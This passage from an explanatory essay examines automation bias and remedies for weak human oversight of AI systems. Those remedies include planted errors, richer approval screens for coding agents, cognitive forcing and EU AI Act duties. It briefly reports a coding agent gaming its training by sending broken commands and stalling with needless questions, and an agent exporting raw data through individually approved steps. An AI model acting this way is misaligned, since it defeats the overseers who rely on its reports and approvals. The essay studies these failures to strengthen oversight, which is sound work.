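The feedback loop depends on every step, so developers can stop it at whichever step is easiest to break. In the example of the two agents, an alert auditor could recheck 200 approved pieces of work from each. If the tired reviewers' approvals were unrelated to correctness, the auditor would find about 16 errors in the plain agent's work and 32 in the fluent agent's. The company would then know that the higher approval rate was misleading. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on preferences can have a place in oversight, provided that someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

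Cursor argues that real users provide some of this protection. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done notice when it fails, and each attempted cheat becomes a bug report. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Cursor's coding agent learned to send broken commands to avoid being penalised, and to put off making changes by asking unnecessary questions. Users would probably find both annoying. The argument is much weaker for the silent defects that programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because users don't report faults they haven't found.

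Automatic tests aren't affected by fatigue or fluent writing, so they can replace human approval where correctness is easy to define, as in a mathematical proof. For most code, they cover only the faults somebody thought to test for, so an agent rewarded for passing them could produce more of the defects they miss.

Developers can also rely less on human ratings by using written rules and other AI models to judge answers. Shapira and colleagues consider their results an argument for doing so, and Sharma and colleagues note that training has already moved well beyond human feedback alone. This reduces the influence of tired reviewers' approvals on the next model. But an AI judge that learned from people's ratings may also favour agreeable answers, so a developer would first have to test it on answers already known to be right or wrong.

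## Which remedies work, and for which problem?

Auditing approvals can keep errors out of an AI's training data, but it doesn't help a pilot who has stopped looking at the gauges and needs a reason to look. A doctor who looks at the evidence but then defers to the machine needs help weighing that evidence. A recommender trained on behaviour it has influenced needs data it didn't shape. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these problems, but much less thoroughly than they have documented the problems.

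### Taking back the controls

One way to get people to monitor an automated task is to have them do it themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A comparison group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

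All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterwards. The experiment ended at most 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often a pilot would have to repeat the exercise over months of flying. It also doesn't show why the break worked. Ten minutes with the gauges might remind people where to look, or just relieve the boredom.

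The main drawback is that people may do the job worse than the machine. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports significantly more tracking errors under manual control than under either of two levels of automation. In the same experiment, when the computer found the target but the pilot still decided whether to fire, people responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. Giving people a permanent share of the work may therefore keep them alert without making them do all of it.

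Manual periods make most sense where the supervisor also needs to keep a skill in practice, and little sense where the machine is far safer than the person, because every manual minute then adds risk.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon in a bag. To keep them alert, software occasionally adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, a method known as threat image projection. The software then tells screeners whether they caught or missed the fake weapon. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback that a real miss would not provide. Because managers know how many fake weapons were added, they can also measure the share that screeners catch.

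A hospital could do the same by swapping 20 of its AI's correct readings for wrong ones in every 1,000 scans. Together with the AI's own 5 errors, that would give the radiologist a wrong reading about once every 40 scans instead of once every 200. If the radiologist caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, the hospital could estimate a detection rate of 60%, but the true rate might be from about 39% to 78%. With 200 planted errors over 10,000 scans, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

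The hospital would have to make convincing fakes and replace each one with the correct reading before it affected a patient. If the fakes had telltale flaws, the radiologist might learn to recognise those instead of real errors. Planted errors also make the AI look worse than it is. The odds that a reading is right would drop from 199:1 to 39:1, so even a perfectly rational radiologist would become about five times as ready to overrule the AI, including when it was right. The hospital would need to count needless overrulings as well as caught errors.

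The case for planted errors rests mostly on laboratory evidence that rarer targets are easier to miss and that feedback helps people keep detecting them. Airports have long used the method, which shows that it is practical but not that it helps screeners catch more real weapons.

### Asking for approval less often

For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents draft before starting work. Six skimmed or rushed their reviews, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

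An attentive reviewer can also make the wrong decision if the request omits relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

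The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
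| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the same facts seemed to add a little, but that difference could be due to chance. The fuller screens took about twice as long to review as the short description, and volunteers found them much more demanding. The volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most programmers do, since half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe.

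Taken at face value, these rates suggest that it may be better to ask less often and show more each time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful:

| Policy | Requests the user sees | Harmful actions that go ahead | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, with a short description | 1,000 | about 16 | 4.5 hours |
| Ask about everything, with the best screen | 1,000 | about 7 | 9.2 hours |
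| Filter first, then ask with the best screen | 100 | about 10 | 55 minutes |

The last row assumes that a filter picks out 100 requests for the user to review, including 27 of the 30 harmful ones, and lets the rest through. The user approves about 7 of the 27, and the 3 that the filter missed go through without review. The second policy looks safer because it assumes that the user reads a thousand detailed requests with the same care, which hardly anyone could do. Filtering also raises harmful requests from 3% to about a quarter of what the user sees, so they are no longer rare.

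This policy depends on a good filter. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' automated monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent's rate of unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But they did not vary how many requests people received, so the evidence for asking less often is still indirect.

Better plans may also help reviewers focus on what matters. Felder and colleagues built a tool that sets out an agent's assumptions and lets developers edit each part of its plan. Sixteen developers who compared it with ordinary planning tools felt more in control when using it and concentrated more on what the software should do and how to verify it. Their reviews also took longer. The comparison covered how developers reviewed plans and what they thought of the experience, so it is weaker evidence about how many faults they would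 catch.

### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing is a remedy for people who see the evidence but don't think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Depending on the forcing design, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the AI's suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI.

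| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also made no clear difference to success across all the meals. Because the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that success on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. That fall could be due to chance, but some loss is expected because people who stop to question wrong advice will also question some right advice.

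Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but the evidence that people disliked those designs is weaker than this suggests. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but that could happen under any design, since trusting people are more likely to follow bad advice. On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they did not rate them significantly lower for trust or willingness to use the system.

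It is also uncertain who benefits from cognitive forcing. The strictest measure required people to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement for it. On that measure, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy hard thinking, but other people gained almost as much on the measure that counted only the choice of ingredient.

Doctors did not benefit in a later experiment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but lowered its accuracy during the experiment from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's classification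 and could then change their answers, while the other half saw it first.

Answering first did not improve accuracy. On the last ten sounds, physicians who answered first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. The physicians' initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, so they must have abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones. They lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable.

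Two differences between the experiments might explain their results. The meal AI failed to recognise an ingredient visible on the plate, so a person who paused to look could find the mistake. A heart murmur is harder to confirm, and the physicians had a strong reason to believe the AI. Forcing may therefore help only when thinking harder is enough to expose the error. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That risk is also difficult to verify on the spot, so the finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

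### Why explanations can backfire

An explanation helps if it makes an error easier to find. For example, if an AI circles the shadow it has called a tumour, the radiologist can check that shadow. But a language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the answer is right, although it may still persuade people.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and picks the opposite otherwise. Explanations that sound equally good in every case raise acceptance to 85%:

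| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 17 |
| User's final score | 62 | 71 |

The user's score goes up because the AI is usually right, but the user misses more of its errors. A company that tracked only the average score would conclude that explanations had improved oversight.

According to *AI Watchdog*, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the models' accuracy.

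Experts may be harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations produced the largest fall in accuracy, about 21%, when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady, although medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This fits the idea that an explanation helps someone who can test its claims. But the heart-sound experiment showed that physicians won't necessarily resist an AI in every task.

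### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A nudge can direct people's suspicion to particular cases, so that they don't have to be suspicious all the time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such nudge with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

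Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light with a numerical accuracy rating for each case. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

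This is good evidence for the combination, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the lights. The lights prompted physicians to think and also gave them a second opinion, which could help even someone who had already thought carefully. That may be why this intervention worked, while just answering first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds.

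A second opinion is useful only if it fails on different cases from the first. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and the physician would have another reason to accept the wrong recommendation. The trial also had errors in half of the recommendations, so physicians would see warnings far more often than with a reliable AI. In ordinary practice, most warnings might be false alarms, and physicians could learn to ignore them.

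### Finding a song the recommender has undervalued

Feedback loops persist when a system never tries the options it has wrongly dismissed. Deliberate exploration addresses this by showing some items regardless of how highly the system rates them.

Suppose a music service has 20 songs. Listeners play song A 50% of the times it appears, and the service rates it the best. They would play song B 60% of the time, but they played it only three of the first ten times it appeared, so the service stopped offering it. They play the other 18 songs 40% of the time on average.

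The service now picks from all 20 songs at random for 5% of its showings, and otherwise continues to show A. Over 100,000 showings, it gets these results:

| | Showings | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| A, as the service's usual choice | 95,000 | 47,500 |
| A, at random | 250 | 125 |
| B, at random | 250 | 150 |
| The other 18 songs, at random | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 49,575 |

The service would have got 50,000 plays by always showing A, so it loses 425 plays by exploring, or less than 1%. In return, the service learns that B's play rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is clearly better than A's. If it makes B its usual choice and keeps exploring, the next 100,000 showings should bring in about 59,000 plays.

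The number of showings needed rises quickly with the size of the catalogue. With a million songs instead of 20, the service would need five billion showings to test each one 250 times in this way. A real service has to explore more selectively, for example by trying songs that resemble a listener's favourites or that it knows little about. It then has to record how likely each song was to appear, so that it can correct for showing some more often than others.

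Exploration can help a system learn people's tastes, but it may not stop those tastes from changing. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a little randomness even sped up the narrowing of interests. Exploration can also have more serious drawbacks than playing someone a dull song. Random police patrols could find crime that police records miss, whereas the filter that discards some officer-discovered crimes only corrects the balance of existing records. But the patrols would take officers away from places where residents had asked for help.

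### Holdouts and diversity targets

A company can test whether a recommender changes people by keeping a random group of users off it. Suppose the average user of a music service with the recommender played 50 different artists a month at the start of the year and 40 at the end, while the average in a holdout group that never had it fell from 50 to 42. The recommender would account for only two of the ten lost artists.

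A holdout must last long enough for tastes to change, and its members may get a worse service in the meantime. The company also has to decide what to show them instead, and that choice can change the result, as it probably did in the Spotify experiment. Even a well-chosen holdout can underestimate the effect on collective diversity, because its members hear songs from friends who use the recommender. Assigning whole cities to one version or the other would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent groups to compare.

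A company that finds its recommendations narrowing can add diversity to what the recommender optimises. For example, it could subtract 0.05 from a song's score for each song of the same genre already on the list. Suppose the list has room for three songs, and the best candidates are three jazz songs with play probabilities of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 and a folk song with 0.55. Without the penalty, the recommender picks all three jazz songs. With the penalty, the second jazz song's score falls to 0.54 after the first goes on the list, so the folk song comes next. The final list has two jazz songs and one folk song, with only 0.03 fewer expected plays.

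This guarantees a more varied list, but listeners may skip the folk song. If every jazz fan gets the same folk song, collective diversity could fall even as each list becomes more varied. Someone also has to choose the categories and the size of the penalty, which are judgements about what kind of variety matters. Overall activity did not change in Pinterest's experiment with skin tones, which suggests that a system can add variety with little loss of engagement.

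### Learning about the options nobody chose

Lenders, hospitals and employers have a harder version of the recommender's problem. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random 100 of the applicants it would normally refuse. If each repaid loan earns £150 and each default costs £1,000, the bank makes £3,500 when 90 of the 100 repay, and learns that it has been refusing profitable customers. If only 70 repay, it loses £19,500 and learns that its caution was justified. The 30 who default may also be left with debts they can't pay.

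Doctors can't ethically withhold needed treatment to improve a dataset, but a hospital can recheck scans that the AI and the radiologist both passed. Random rechecks are expensive when errors are rare. With two errors in every 997 accepted scans, a hospital would need about 1,500 rechecks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Tracking patients' outcomes may be a cheaper way to find serious errors.

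Cognitive forcing could also supply independent data, even where it does not improve the final decision. If physicians record an answer before seeing the AI's, the hospital can track how often the two disagree. Suppose physicians working alone are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, they would disagree with it in 34% of cases. If its accuracy dropped to 50%, they would disagree in 50% of cases, and if it was always wrong, in 70%. Anyone comparing these rates across many physicians could notice a failure that most of them had missed individually. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale. The initial answers would also be safer to use as training labels than the final ones.

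### What European law requires

Few of these measures help if an organisation has no reason to adopt them. The European Union's AI Act is meant to provide one for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in education and criminal proceedings as well as safety components in certain products. The Act appears to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

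Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses the Act lists, such as those in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

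Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides responsibility badly. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, who controls workload and training. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision was. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

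In the cockpit experiments, explaining automation bias to participants did not reduce omission errors, which partly supports doubts about awareness as a remedy. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and still leave the overseer with no practical way to find a mistake.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, questions the assumptions behind such rules. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a decision does not stop being automated just because a person has the final say. It proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were autonomous and apply effective oversight.

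One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. That alone doesn't prove they were wrong to, because one would also expect frequent agreement with a good tool.

EDPS also challenges the assumption that overseers have the power to intervene. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. That figure doesn't establish how many grades were unfair, because teachers can be too generous. The stronger evidence is that the regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was used. Without the power to change an outcome, overseers can't correct it, however good their attention and judgement.

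In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green takes this criticism further. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and by letting agencies and developers shift blame to the person supervising the algorithm. Green would require a government agency to justify why an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before using it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

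One way to produce that evidence is to plant errors in realistic cases. If an agency plants 100 errors and its staff catch 90, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94%. The agency can decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, and count how many correct decisions the staff overturned. It should run the test with its own staff at their normal workload, because a remedy that works for online volunteers may fail with doctors.

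Green's proposal could delay useful systems while leaving worse human decisions in place. An agency that makes many errors without an algorithm shouldn't have to prove that supervised automation is perfect. A fair test would compare staff using the algorithm, staff alone and the algorithm alone on the same cases. If staff supervision doesn't improve on the algorithm alone, the agency would have to justify the algorithm by its performance without supervision or not use it.
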